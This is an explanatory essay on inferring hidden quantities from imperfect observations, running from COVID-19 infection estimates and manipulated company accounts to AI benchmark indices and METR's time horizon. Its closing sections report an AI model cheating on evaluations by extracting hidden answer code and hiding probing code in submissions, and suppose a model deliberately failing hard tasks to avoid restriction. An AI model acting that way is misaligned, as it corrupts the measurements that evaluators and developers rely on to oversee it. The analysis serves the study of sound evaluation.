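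The product of infections and the reporting fraction is one doubling higher than both filters predicted, and each filter splits that doubling between the two quantities in proportion to their prior variances. Anna's filter, with a variance of 1 for infections and 0.25 for the reporting fraction, estimates 1,741 infections and a fraction of 46 per cent. Ben's, with the variances reversed, estimates 1,149 infections and a fraction of 70 per cent. The standard deviation for infections falls to 0.45 doublings in both filters and stays there.

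Anna's uncertainty about infections fell well below its initial standard deviation of one doubling, but only part of that drop came from the reports. The reports determined just the product of infections and the reporting fraction, and the rest of the drop came from her assumption that she knew the reporting fraction fairly well. Both filters predicted the same number of reports with the same variance every day, so comparing their predictions with the reports can't show whose estimate is better.

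If both infections and the reporting fraction can drift, the filter divides every lasting change in the reports between them in proportion to their process-noise variances. Assuming a constant reporting fraction sets its variance to zero, so the filter attributes the whole change to infections. In the opening example, such a filter would estimate no growth.

### A second instrument

A measurement that depends only on infections or only on the reporting fraction can separate the two. A survey that tests people at random measures infections without going through the reporting system, so it adds the row $(1\ \ 0)$ to $H$, and the observability matrix then has rank two. If the survey gives an estimate of 2,000 infections on a day with 400 reports, the estimated reporting fraction is 20 per cent.

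*Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys* (Irons and Raftery, 2021) combined random surveys in Indiana and Ohio with deaths, cases and test counts to estimate infections in every American state. It found that about 60 per cent of infections had gone unreported, and that about 20 per cent of the population had been infected by early March 2021. The surveys don't measure reporting in the other states, so the estimates there presumably depend more on the model.

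Countries without surveys can use deaths as the second measurement. *Reconstructing the early global dynamics of under-ascertained COVID-19 cases and infections* assumes that about 1.4 per cent of people with symptoms die. If a country records 7 deaths per 100 cases, after adjusting for delays, it is detecting about $1.4/7$, or 20 per cent, of its symptomatic cases. If the true fatality ratio were 0.7 per cent, the country would be detecting only 10 per cent, and it would have twice as many symptomatic cases as the first estimate. Deaths can separate the number of cases from the fraction detected only because the modeller treats the fatality ratio as roughly known.

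Antibody surveys need an observation model too. *Global seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies*, a review of such surveys, found 18.1 times as many past infections as the official counts, with regional ratios from 6 to 602. Only 31 per cent of the studies had corrected for errors in the antibody test. These corrections typically changed an estimate by 1.1 percentage points, a large change relative to the median estimate of 4.5 per cent.

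An instrument can also measure growth alone. Infected people in a growing epidemic caught the virus more recently, on average, than those in a shrinking one, so the amount of virus in their samples has a different distribution. *Estimating epidemiologic dynamics from cross-sectional viral load distributions* uses this difference to estimate growth from random samples taken over one to three days. The estimate doesn't depend on the number of tests, provided that the people tested are chosen at random.

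### Checking the innovations

Errors in a filter's model are usually found by checking its innovations. If the model is right, the innovations divided by their standard deviations, $e_t/\sqrt{S_t}$, have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated over time. An average far from zero indicates a bias. If the squares average well above one, the stated variance is too small. If each innovation tends to resemble the one before, the filter is adapting too slowly.

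These checks are good at detecting the lag caused by misjudged growth. In the earlier example with $Q = 1$ and $R = 5$, suppose true growth exceeds the assumed growth by 1 per period. Once the lag has settled, the standardised innovations average exactly 1 instead of 0. Over ten periods, a two-sided test of the average at the 5 per cent level would detect this almost nine times in ten. A test on the sum of squares, which should lie between 3.2 and 20.5, would detect it only about four times in ten, so it is worth running more than one check.

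The same checks can reveal *filter divergence*, in which the actual error keeps growing while the filter's computed variance stays small. The innovations grow with the error unless it lies in a direction that the observations don't measure.

A *calibration test* compares predicted probabilities with what later happened. For each observation, the analyst records the probability that the prediction gave to values below the observed one. If the predictions are well calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 0 and 1, the prediction intervals are too narrow.

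Nowcasts of late reports are checked against the final counts, which include the late reports but not the infections that were never reported. Even perfect coverage therefore gives no information about the reporting fraction. Steyn and colleagues' first model for New Zealand also had good coverage, although it treated imported cases as local transmission.

### Errors that imitate a change of state

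Suppose every observation contains an extra error of the form $Hc$, where $c$ is some fixed change in the state. Then

$$y = Hx + Hc + v = H(x + c) + v$$

A state of $x + c$ would have produced exactly the same observations. A least-squares estimate moves by $c$, and the residuals (the differences between the observations and the fitted values) don't change.

Suppose four readings of a growing quantity are 10, 12, 13 and 15. The best straight line rises by 1.6 per period, with residuals of −0.1, 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1. If an instrument fault adds 0, 2, 4 and 6 to the readings, they become 10, 14, 17 and 21, and the line rises by 3.6 per period. The residuals are unchanged, so any test that uses only the residuals gives the same result with or without the fault.

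An error with a different pattern shows up partly in the residuals. If the fault had added 6 to the last reading only, the line would have moved up by 4.2 at that point and the last residual would have grown by 1.8, so 70 per cent of the error would still have gone into the estimate.

A running filter cannot distinguish an instrument error from the state if the error has been there from the start, the prior for the initial state is vague, and the error changes over time the way a state does in the process model. An error that begins suddenly causes a few large innovations, but so does a real jump of the same size, so the innovations show that something changed but not whether it was the state or the instrument. An error that builds up slowly enough to pass for process noise may cause no large innovations at all.

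A falling reporting fraction is an error of this kind, because on the logarithmic scale, halving the fraction lowers the reports by the same amount as halving infections. Only outside evidence can expose it, such as a random survey or an audit of the reporting system, in which an auditor submits samples with known results and counts how many come back correct.

### Reporters with an interest in the report

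The errors discussed so far were not deliberate, but analysts learn about many hidden quantities from sources that gain from a particular estimate. For example, a company close to insolvency publishes accounts that its creditors use to decide whether to lend.

Duffie and Lando (2001), in *Term Structures of Credit Spreads with Incomplete Accounting Information*, treat the company's assets as a hidden state. The logarithm of assets follows a random walk in continuous time with drift $m$ and volatility $\sigma$:

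$$Z_t = Z_0 + mt + \sigma W_t$$

The owners know the assets exactly. They liquidate the company when assets fall to the threshold below which the hope of recovery no longer justifies paying interest on the debt. Creditors know the threshold but see only a periodic report, $Y_t = Z_t + U_t$, where the accounting noise $U_t$ is Gaussian and independent of the assets.

Creditors also see that the company still exists, which is an observation too. If its log assets were $a$ above the threshold at the last exact report and are $b$ above it now, the probability that they never touched the threshold in between is

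$$1 - e^{-2ab/(\sigma^2 t)}$$

The update step multiplies the predicted probability of each asset value by the probability of the report given that value, and by the probability that a company now at that value would have survived until now. In Duffie and Lando's numerical example, the default threshold is 78, volatility is 5 per cent a year, and an exact report a year ago put assets at 86.3. A company with assets now only 1 per cent above the threshold would have survived the year about 55 per cent of the time. Survival therefore makes values just above the threshold less likely and rules out values below it.

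Suppose the new report is 86.3 again, with noise of 10 per cent. The noise has four times the variance of a year's change in assets, so a Kalman filter that ignored survival would give the report a weight of 0.2. The probability of default within a year is about 6.7 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent if creditors knew that assets were 86.3. Default risk rises steeply as assets approach the threshold, so the possibility that assets are lower than reported raises the probability more than the possibility that they are higher reduces it. The 10 per cent is an illustration, since Duffie and Lando had no evidence of how noisy accounts are.

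The noise also changes what can happen in the next few days. If creditors knew the assets exactly, they would know that a company some distance above the threshold needs time to fall that far, so its risk of defaulting in the next instant would be zero. With noisy accounts, it might already be almost there. The *default intensity*, the probability of default per unit of time over a very short period, is

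$$\lambda_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2 f'(\underline{z})$$

where $f$ is the creditors' probability density for log assets and $f'(\underline{z})$ is its slope at the threshold. The density is zero at the threshold itself, so the slope measures how much probability lies just above it. In a short period of length $h$, log assets move up or down by about $\sigma\sqrt{h}$. The probability of being within one such step is about $f'(\underline{z})\,\sigma^2 h$, and half of the companies there will step down. This explains why lenders demand extra interest even on loans that a company must repay very soon.

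In this model, the owners choose only when to liquidate and cannot influence the accounting noise. One extension lets errors persist from one report to the next, but they remain independent of the assets. Real owners can influence the accounts, and have the strongest reason to do so when the company is near the threshold. If assets fall by 3 per cent a year and each report overstates them by 3 percentage points more than the last, the company looks stable in its accounts. The innovations look normal, and the creditors don't discover the decline until the company is liquidated.

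Creditors who suspect this can discount the reports, but their observation model must then include the owners' incentives and what the owners expect creditors to believe. Duffie and Lando avoid a related problem by assuming that the company's shares don't trade publicly, so creditors can't use a share price to infer what the owners know.

A company's survival is harder to fake than its reports. At assets of 86.3, the company in the example earns about 4.3 a year and owes 5.2 in interest after tax, so its owners pay in about 0.9 a year to keep it operating. They would stop if assets fell below 78. An observation that costs the reporter money in this way can serve as a second instrument, although here it shows only that assets are above 78.

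In a *stress test*, bank supervisors specify a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and project each bank's losses and remaining capital under it. In state-space terms, this is a predict step under deliberately bad conditions. It adds information about how the bank would respond to a shock, but it starts from the bank's accounts.

Suppose a bank reports capital of 12 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, and a stress scenario would lower that by 6 percentage points. The bank ends with 6 per cent and passes, because the minimum is 4.5. If the accounts omit losses of 3 points that have already occurred, the bank really starts at 9, ends at 3 and should have failed. A harsher scenario leaves more room for such errors but doesn't measure them. Supervisors have to measure them by examining the starting point separately, for example by sending inspectors to value a sample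 of the loans.

### Bounds instead of estimates

When nobody knows the observation model, an analyst can report the whole range of values that the data and a few defensible assumptions allow. Economists call this *partial identification*. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, applied it to the share of people who had been infected by a given date in Illinois, New York and Italy. They divide the population into people who tested positive, people who tested negative and people who had no test:

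$$P(\text{infected}) = P(\text{pos}) + P(\text{infected} \mid \text{neg})\,P(\text{neg}) + P(\text{infected} \mid \text{untested})\,P(\text{untested})$$

Official records give the numbers of people who tested positive, tested negative and were not tested, but the infection rates in the last two groups are unknown. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested 0.5 per cent of its population, so if the infection rate among the untested could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the range for the whole population would be more than 99 percentage points wide.

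Manski and Molinari narrow it with these assumptions:

- Positive results are always correct.
- Between 10 and 40 per cent of people who tested negative were in fact infected.
- The infection rate among the untested is no higher than among the tested, because doctors mostly tested people with symptoms or known contacts.
- Each person had at most one test, and nobody caught the disease twice.

In Illinois, 19.5 per cent of those tested were positive. The infection rate among the tested was therefore at most $0.195 + 0.4 \times 0.805$, or 51.7 per cent, which is also the upper limit for the untested. If none of the untested were infected, the overall rate could be as low as $0.005 \times (0.195 + 0.1 \times 0.805)$, or about 0.1 per cent. Manski's *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (2020) gives later bounds for the same places.

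| Place | Tested by 6 April | Positive among tested | Infected by 6 April | Infected by 24 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.5% | 19.5% | 0.1–51.7% | 0.4–52.5% |
| New York | 1.7% | 40.8% | 0.8–64.5% | 1.7–61.8% |
| Italy | 1.2% | 18.4% | 0.3–51.0% | 0.6–47.1% |

People infected by 6 April still count as infected by 24 April, so an upper limit for a later date also applies to earlier dates. For Italy, this lowers the limit for 6 April from 51.0 to 47.1 per cent. Later data improve an estimate of the past here, as they do in smoothing.

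The upper limits depend heavily on the assumption about negative tests. Manski and Molinari assume that up to 40 per cent of the people who tested negative were infected, so the upper limits would have been 40 per cent even if every test had been negative. If at most 10 per cent of those people were infected, the limit for Illinois on 6 April would be about 28 per cent. Manski and Molinari had little evidence for the 40 per cent figure, and they call for better measurement of test accuracy as well as random testing.

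The bounds do rule out some fatality rates. In Italy, 12.5 per cent of confirmed cases had died by 6 April. There were more infections than confirmed cases, and Manski and Molinari calculate that at most 8.6 per cent of infected people had died by then, if the records of deaths were accurate.

### Acting on wide bounds

An estimate that between 0.4 and 52.5 per cent of the population has been infected seems useless to a government deciding whether to reopen schools, because almost everyone is still susceptible at the low end, while about half the population may be immune at the high end. Manski and Molinari reply that a narrower range requires stronger assumptions, and that they saw no credible basis for any. Readers who can defend a stronger assumption can add it and recalculate.

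Benatia, Godefroy and Lewis (2024), in *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data*, make a stronger assumption. They estimate how the share of positive tests changes as a state tests more people, and extend that relationship to the whole population. For the first wave in the United States, this gives 12 infections per identified case. Twelve times New York's confirmed cases on 6 April would be about 8 per cent of its population, well inside the bounds. The estimate's agreement with antibody surveys and total excess deaths is good evidence that the assumption was reasonable, but much of that evidence did not exist in early April 2020, when governments had to act.

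Manski himself replies that a decision-maker can act sensibly without a single estimate. They can drop any option that is worse than some other option no matter what the truth is. For choosing among the rest, he favours *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given situation is the difference between its result and the best result available in that situation.

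Suppose the loss from staying closed is 40 whatever the infection rate, while the loss from reopening is 100 if few people are immune and 10 if many are. Reopening then has a regret of 60 if few are immune, and staying closed has a regret of 30 if many are. Staying closed has the smaller maximum regret, so the rule selects it over reopening. But if a third of the regions reopen, the regret is 20 in either case, so the maximum is lower than under either uniform policy. Manski calls this *adaptive diversification*, because the government can also compare the regions and adjust the share as it learns.

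The calculation treats regions as separate, although infected people travel between them. Manski also concedes that American states choose their policies instead of receiving them at random, which makes their results harder to compare. Another weakness of minimax regret here is that it gives the ends of the range full influence, however unlikely they are. The high end for Illinois comes mostly from the weakly supported 40 per cent. A Bayesian would give such extremes little weight, but only by using a prior that the reports could not correct if it were wrong.

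## From test scores to AI capability

Nobody can directly observe how capable an AI model is. Developers and outside evaluators infer its capability from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is an observation of a hidden quantity, like a count of reported cases. The score also depends on how hard the tasks are, how much computing power the testers used and whether the model had already seen the answers, so estimating capability from scores requires an observation model.

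Researchers mostly rely on two measures of AI capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single number for each AI model. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that an AI model completes with a stated probability, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, publishes the index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that the score of AI model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows an S-shaped curve:

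$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the AI model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50 per cent. The slope $\alpha_b$ is high when a benchmark's tasks are all similarly hard, so scores climb from near 0 to near 100 per cent over a narrow range of capability.

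Most AI models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, but they can still be compared through the benchmarks they share. Suppose all slopes are 1, and an older AI model scores 88 per cent on an easy test and 50 per cent on a hard one. Inverting the curve puts it 2 units above the easy test and level with the hard one, so the hard test is 2 units harder. A newer AI model has a score only on the hard test, 73 per cent. That puts it 1 unit above the hard test and so 3 units above the easy one, on which it should score about 95 per cent.

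Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by least squares. They had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

These numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Infections and the reporting fraction were unidentifiable in a similar way, but here the problem is harmless. Ho and colleagues fix the zero and unit by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

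It is a more serious problem if a benchmark becomes easier over time, for instance because its answers have leaked onto the internet. The equation has only one difficulty per benchmark, so the resulting higher scores inflate the capability estimates of newer AI models.

### What a single number leaves out

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe what an AI model can do, and they chose it for simplicity. Some of what it leaves out appears in the residuals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI models on real problems in open-source software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

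The index therefore depends partly on which tests an AI model has taken. If a model's capability is 3 in coding and 2 with images, coding tests alone would give an index of 3, while an even mix of similar coding and image tests would give about 2.5. A developer can raise a model's index by publishing only the most flattering results.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that ability has a single dimension in *AI Cartography*, using more than 4,000 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared how well different structures predicted answers held out of the fit. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a structure with a single general ability scored 0.90, and one that added a separate ability for each benchmark scored 0.95. So one number predicts most answers well, but it misses some real differences between benchmarks.

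The same study found that answers to different questions remain correlated after the fit has accounted for ability, whichever structure the team tried. This violates the assumption that errors in different observations are independent, so tests look more precise than they are. For example, if every pair of questions in a 100-question test has a leftover correlation of 0.05, the test is only about as informative as 17 independent questions. Many leaderboard entries are variants of a few base models, so the study's figures may not apply to the leading commercial AI models.

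### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the difficulty of tasks separately instead of estimating it from AI models' scores. As Lee (2026) describes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR hired programmers and recorded how long they took. The easiest tasks take a few seconds and the hardest about 30 hours. METR then fits a logistic curve to each AI model's successes and failures:

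$$P(\text{success on task } j) = \sigma\big(\beta_m\,(\log_2 h_m - \log_2 \ell_j)\big)$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the human working time for task $j$, and $h_m$ is the AI model's time horizon, the human working time at which it has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task. The curve is the same as in the Epoch index, but the difficulty is the logarithm of human time. The horizon is in hours, and METR can fit the curve to each AI model separately.

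A horizon of 12 hours means that the AI model has a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks that take people 12 hours, not that it works for 12 hours or can be trusted with any 12-hour task. If $\beta_m$ is 0.6, the model reaches an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks about 2.3 doublings shorter, which take people less than two and a half hours.

The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it rises roughly as assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An analyst who expects steady doublings could mistake the first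 jump for an acceleration.

The two measures broadly agree. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line relating the capability score to the logarithm of the time horizon explains 85 per cent of the variation between AI models. Their formula gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, close to METR's estimate.

### Which parts of a filter are missing

Both methods have an observation model, but neither has a process model.

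| Part | Epoch index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden quantity | Capability on an arbitrary scale | Capability in hours of human work |
| Difficulty of tests | Estimated from AI models' scores | Measured or estimated human working time |
| Process model | None | None |
| Error bars | Change that makes the fit 5% worse | 95% confidence interval |

If a developer leaves a released AI model unchanged, its capability stays the same and doesn't need a process model. The *frontier*, the highest capability of any AI model at a given date, released or not, does change. Ho and colleagues deliberately left time out of their fit so that any trend in their results would come from the scores. The disadvantage is that when a new AI model has few informative scores, the fit can't use earlier AI models to predict its capability.

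Both observation models resemble *item response theory*, a family of statistical models for exams, and political scientists have already added process models to it. In *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model*, Chen, Montgomery and Garnett (2025) review methods that treat votes or survey answers as observations of a person's changing views. One common choice is a random walk, whose prior variance grows with every period. Chen and colleagues warn that this can exaggerate late values, and they cite extreme scores for Supreme Court justices near the end of their careers. They instead use a Gaussian process with a constant mean and variance. That suits political views, but it would pull estimates of a steadily rising quantity back toward the average. (They also object that a random walk cannot use later observations to estimate earlier values. This is true of a filter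 but not of a smoother.)

For the AI frontier, one could instead use the two-part state from the Kalman filter section, with a level $x_t$ and a drifting growth rate. The observation model would be

$$P(y_{j,t} = 1) = \sigma\big(\alpha_j\,(x_t - D_j)\big)$$

where $y_{j,t}$ is 1 if the best AI model in period $t$ passes task $j$. Because the observations are pass-fail results on an S-shaped curve, an analyst would need a particle filter or one of the approximate Kalman filters. Such a filter would inherit every error in the difficulties $D_j$, and would need enough tasks that the best AI models sometimes fail.

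### Saturation

A benchmark is *saturated* when strong AI models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. The S-shaped curve shows how much information remains. If capability rises by a small amount, the probability $p$ of passing a task rises by $\alpha p(1-p)$ times that amount. The variance of a single pass-fail result is $p(1-p)$. The information that the result carries about capability is the square of the sensitivity divided by the variance:

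$$I = \frac{\big(\alpha\, p(1-p)\big)^2}{p(1-p)} = \alpha^2\, p(1-p)$$

For a slope of 1, the information from one task is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.029 at $p = 0.97$, about 8.6 times less. A hundred tasks that an AI model passes 97 per cent of the time provide about as much information about its capability as 12 tasks that it passes half the time.

In a filter, this loss of information lowers the gain. Suppose the prediction for the frontier has a variance of 0.1 and the test has 100 independent tasks. The test's error variance is about one divided by its total information, or 0.04 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.34 at $p = 0.97$. The gain drops from 0.71 to 0.23, so at the higher $p$ the estimate depends mostly on the process model.

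Tasks that are too hard are just as uninformative, since $p(1-p)$ is the same at 3 per cent as at 97. Ho and colleagues think their index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few AI models have scored well on them yet.

Saturation widens the confidence interval around a time horizon, because the data no longer set a clear upper limit once an AI model solves many of the longest tasks. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. According to Lee, METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved an earlier estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

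Technical choices also matter more when the data are weak. METR (2026) reported in March that it had fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty in the fit that works like a prior. The fix lowered the estimated horizons of recent AI models by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on earlier ones.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off from their jobs. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks with much longer estimated human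 times. Errors in those estimates carry over to the time horizon. If people would need half as long as METR estimates for all the tasks that determine an AI model's horizon, the true horizon is half the reported one.

### Reading the transcripts of solved tasks

Two AI models may solve the same task in different ways, but a pass-fail score does not record the difference. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether that difference contains usable information about capability.

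The study simulates saturation with historical data. For each half-year, the reference models are AI models from the previous half-year, and a task counts as saturated if the three best reference models all solve it. The estimation methods receive only the transcripts of saturated tasks that an AI model solved, so they can't use its success rate. From these transcripts, they predict the model's capability on the harder tasks. The researchers measure that capability separately with item response theory. The main test covers 16 AI models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

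The best method was *pairwise judging*, in which a language model compares two transcripts at a time for signs of capability. The researchers then convert these comparisons into an estimate using the reference models' known capabilities.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline: average of the reference models | 1.37 |
| Text embeddings | 1.01 |
| Scoring each transcript alone | 1.01 |
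| Simple features, such as length | 0.86 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging reduced the error by a factor of about 5.3 and was the only method with a statistically significant overall advantage. By domain, its advantage was significant only in coding and cybersecurity. But the baseline is easy to beat, because it predicts that new AI models will be no better than the average of the previous half-year's. A process model with a growth rate would have been a harder baseline to beat.

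The judges also rely heavily on the AI model's written reasoning, which companies often hide. Removing the reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity. When the researchers tested six commercial AI models on coding without it, they still beat the baseline for all six.

The method failed when AI models began writing out long chains of thought before answering. These *reasoning models* first entered the study's data in early 2025. Judges calibrated on the AI models of late 2024 underestimated the mathematical capability of all five reasoning models in the test by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the three other AI models of that period. Hiding the reasoning text lowered the error only to 3.37, so the text was probably not the whole cause.

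This is drift in the observation model. The relation between transcripts and capability had changed, but the judges still applied the old one. Results on harder tasks exposed the error, but an evaluator whose tests were all saturated would have had no such results to check.

### Faulty and leaked tasks

Errors in a test's answer key make a strong AI model look weaker than it is. Lee reports that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 per cent. Suppose an AI model scores 91 per cent and the slope is 1. An analyst who ignores the ceiling would estimate the model's ability at 2.3 units above the test's difficulty. If the true maximum is 93.5 per cent, the model answers about 97 per cent of the sound questions correctly, and the estimate rises to 3.6 units. Ignoring the ceiling also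 makes each question look about eleven times as informative as it is.

When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January 2026, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or AI models could easily exploit them. Confusing descriptions lower the measured horizon, exploitable tasks raise it, and scoring errors can do either.

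Leaked tasks make newer AI models look stronger, because their training data are more likely to include the answers. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which measures how fast the price of AI falls at constant quality, checks for this problem. Its capability scale is based on 4,605 scores, and ten benchmarks link older AI models to newer ones. One of Zhu's tests could check nine of these benchmarks. Six were easier or harder for newer AI models than the models' overall capability would predict, in a pattern consistent with leaks.

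Zhu then removed the six benchmarks and refitted the scale. The ranking of the AI models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new ranks. But the distances between models changed enough that, with two of three methods, the part of the price decline due to rising capability fell by about half. With the third, the overall change was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

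The same problem would affect a filter, because its innovations are distances on this scale. Stretching the top of the scale makes progress look faster even if every AI model is ranked correctly.

### Effort and budget

*Elicitation* is the effort, tools and computing power that testers use to bring out an AI model's best performance. Suppose an AI model solves a task in 20 per cent of attempts, and the tester can check answers automatically. If the attempts are independent, ten of them will produce at least one solution 89 per cent of the time. That is a rise of 3.5 units on the scale of the S-shaped curve if the slope is 1, even though the AI model has not changed. A capability estimate therefore means little unless testers report how much elicitation they used, and a test that uses little tends to underestimate what a determined user could achieve.

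The scores behind capability indices come from testers who put in different amounts of effort. Ho and colleagues note that their outside sources generally don't run all AI models with the same supporting software. In Zhu's data, 26 per cent of all scores, and 40 per cent of those on the ten linking benchmarks, come from the AI model's own developer. Developers have the means and the motive to get a high score, so part of the difference between two AI models' scores may come from who tested them.

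An observation model could include the budget and the tester as known inputs. Zhu's data have more than one published score for 357 combinations of AI model and benchmark, and the differences between those scores could help estimate how much the test conditions matter. METR's *Notes* include time-horizon measurements with two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, and a survey of ways to compare AI agents as spending changes.

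### Passing the test and doing the job

Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can grade. To find out how well such grades reflect useful work, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether an AI model or a person had written each change.

Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, and METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by that figure. The adjusted acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests were not good enough to accept.

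So the automatic score overstates how useful the AI models' work is as delivered. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had one attempt and no feedback, and better prompting might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

The share of test-passing work that is acceptable acts like the reporting fraction in an epidemic, so automatic scores track the growth of useful capability only if that share stays constant. METR found that automatic scores rose faster than acceptance rates by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When the analysis included only AI models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. These estimates are too uncertain to establish whether the gap is widening.

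METR has also listed ways its time-horizon tasks differ from real work. They are scored automatically, involve no other agents, and seldom have limited resources or penalties for mistakes. Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That is a fair warning against treating a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of someone's job. But the horizon agrees with the Epoch index, which shows that it does measure differences between AI models, at least on gradable tasks.

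More realistic measurements have begun to appear. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that AI models handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark extrapolations suggest. METR's November 2026 update includes tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that AI models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

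### When an AI model cheats

METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's AI model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR considers a model to be cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass.

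METR calculated the 50 per cent time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

A simplified example shows how much the treatment of cheating can matter. Suppose an AI model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the analyst discards those attempts and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the horizons are 6, 16 and 43 hours respectively. In GPT-5.6 Sol's case, discarding the attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

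Each way of handling cheating is a different observation model. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the AI model couldn't have solved the task honestly, so it underestimates one that took a shortcut it didn't need. Discarding attempts that involved cheating assumes that cheating is unrelated to whether an honest attempt would have succeeded. If AI models cheat mostly on tasks they can't solve, this removes failures and makes the estimated horizon too long. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to get a high score by any means, which may matter for security but isn't the ability to do the task.

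If METR detected all the cheating, the first and last rows are bounds on the estimate of honest capability, like Manski and Molinari's bounds on infections. Undetected cheating would push all three figures up. Repeating the same test would give more data but wouldn't show which treatment of the cheating is right. To find out, METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, perhaps with clearer instructions, since it believes the wording of prompts and tasks influences how often AI models cheat.

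METR calls none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using the trend this way is an informal predict step, and a filter would also stay close to its prediction when the observation is this noisy. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had been a real leap, relying on the trend would have hidden part of it. OpenAI supplied the other scores and also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response.

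### Deliberate underperformance

An AI model could also fail tasks on purpose, for example if good results would lead its developer to restrict it, and its measured capability would then be too low. If it failed a random fifth of the tasks it could solve, its score would level off at 80 per cent even on the easiest ones, and an evaluator might notice. But if it failed only tasks above a certain difficulty, its scores could be identical to those of a weaker model, just as an instrument error that imitates a change of state leaves the same residuals as a real change.

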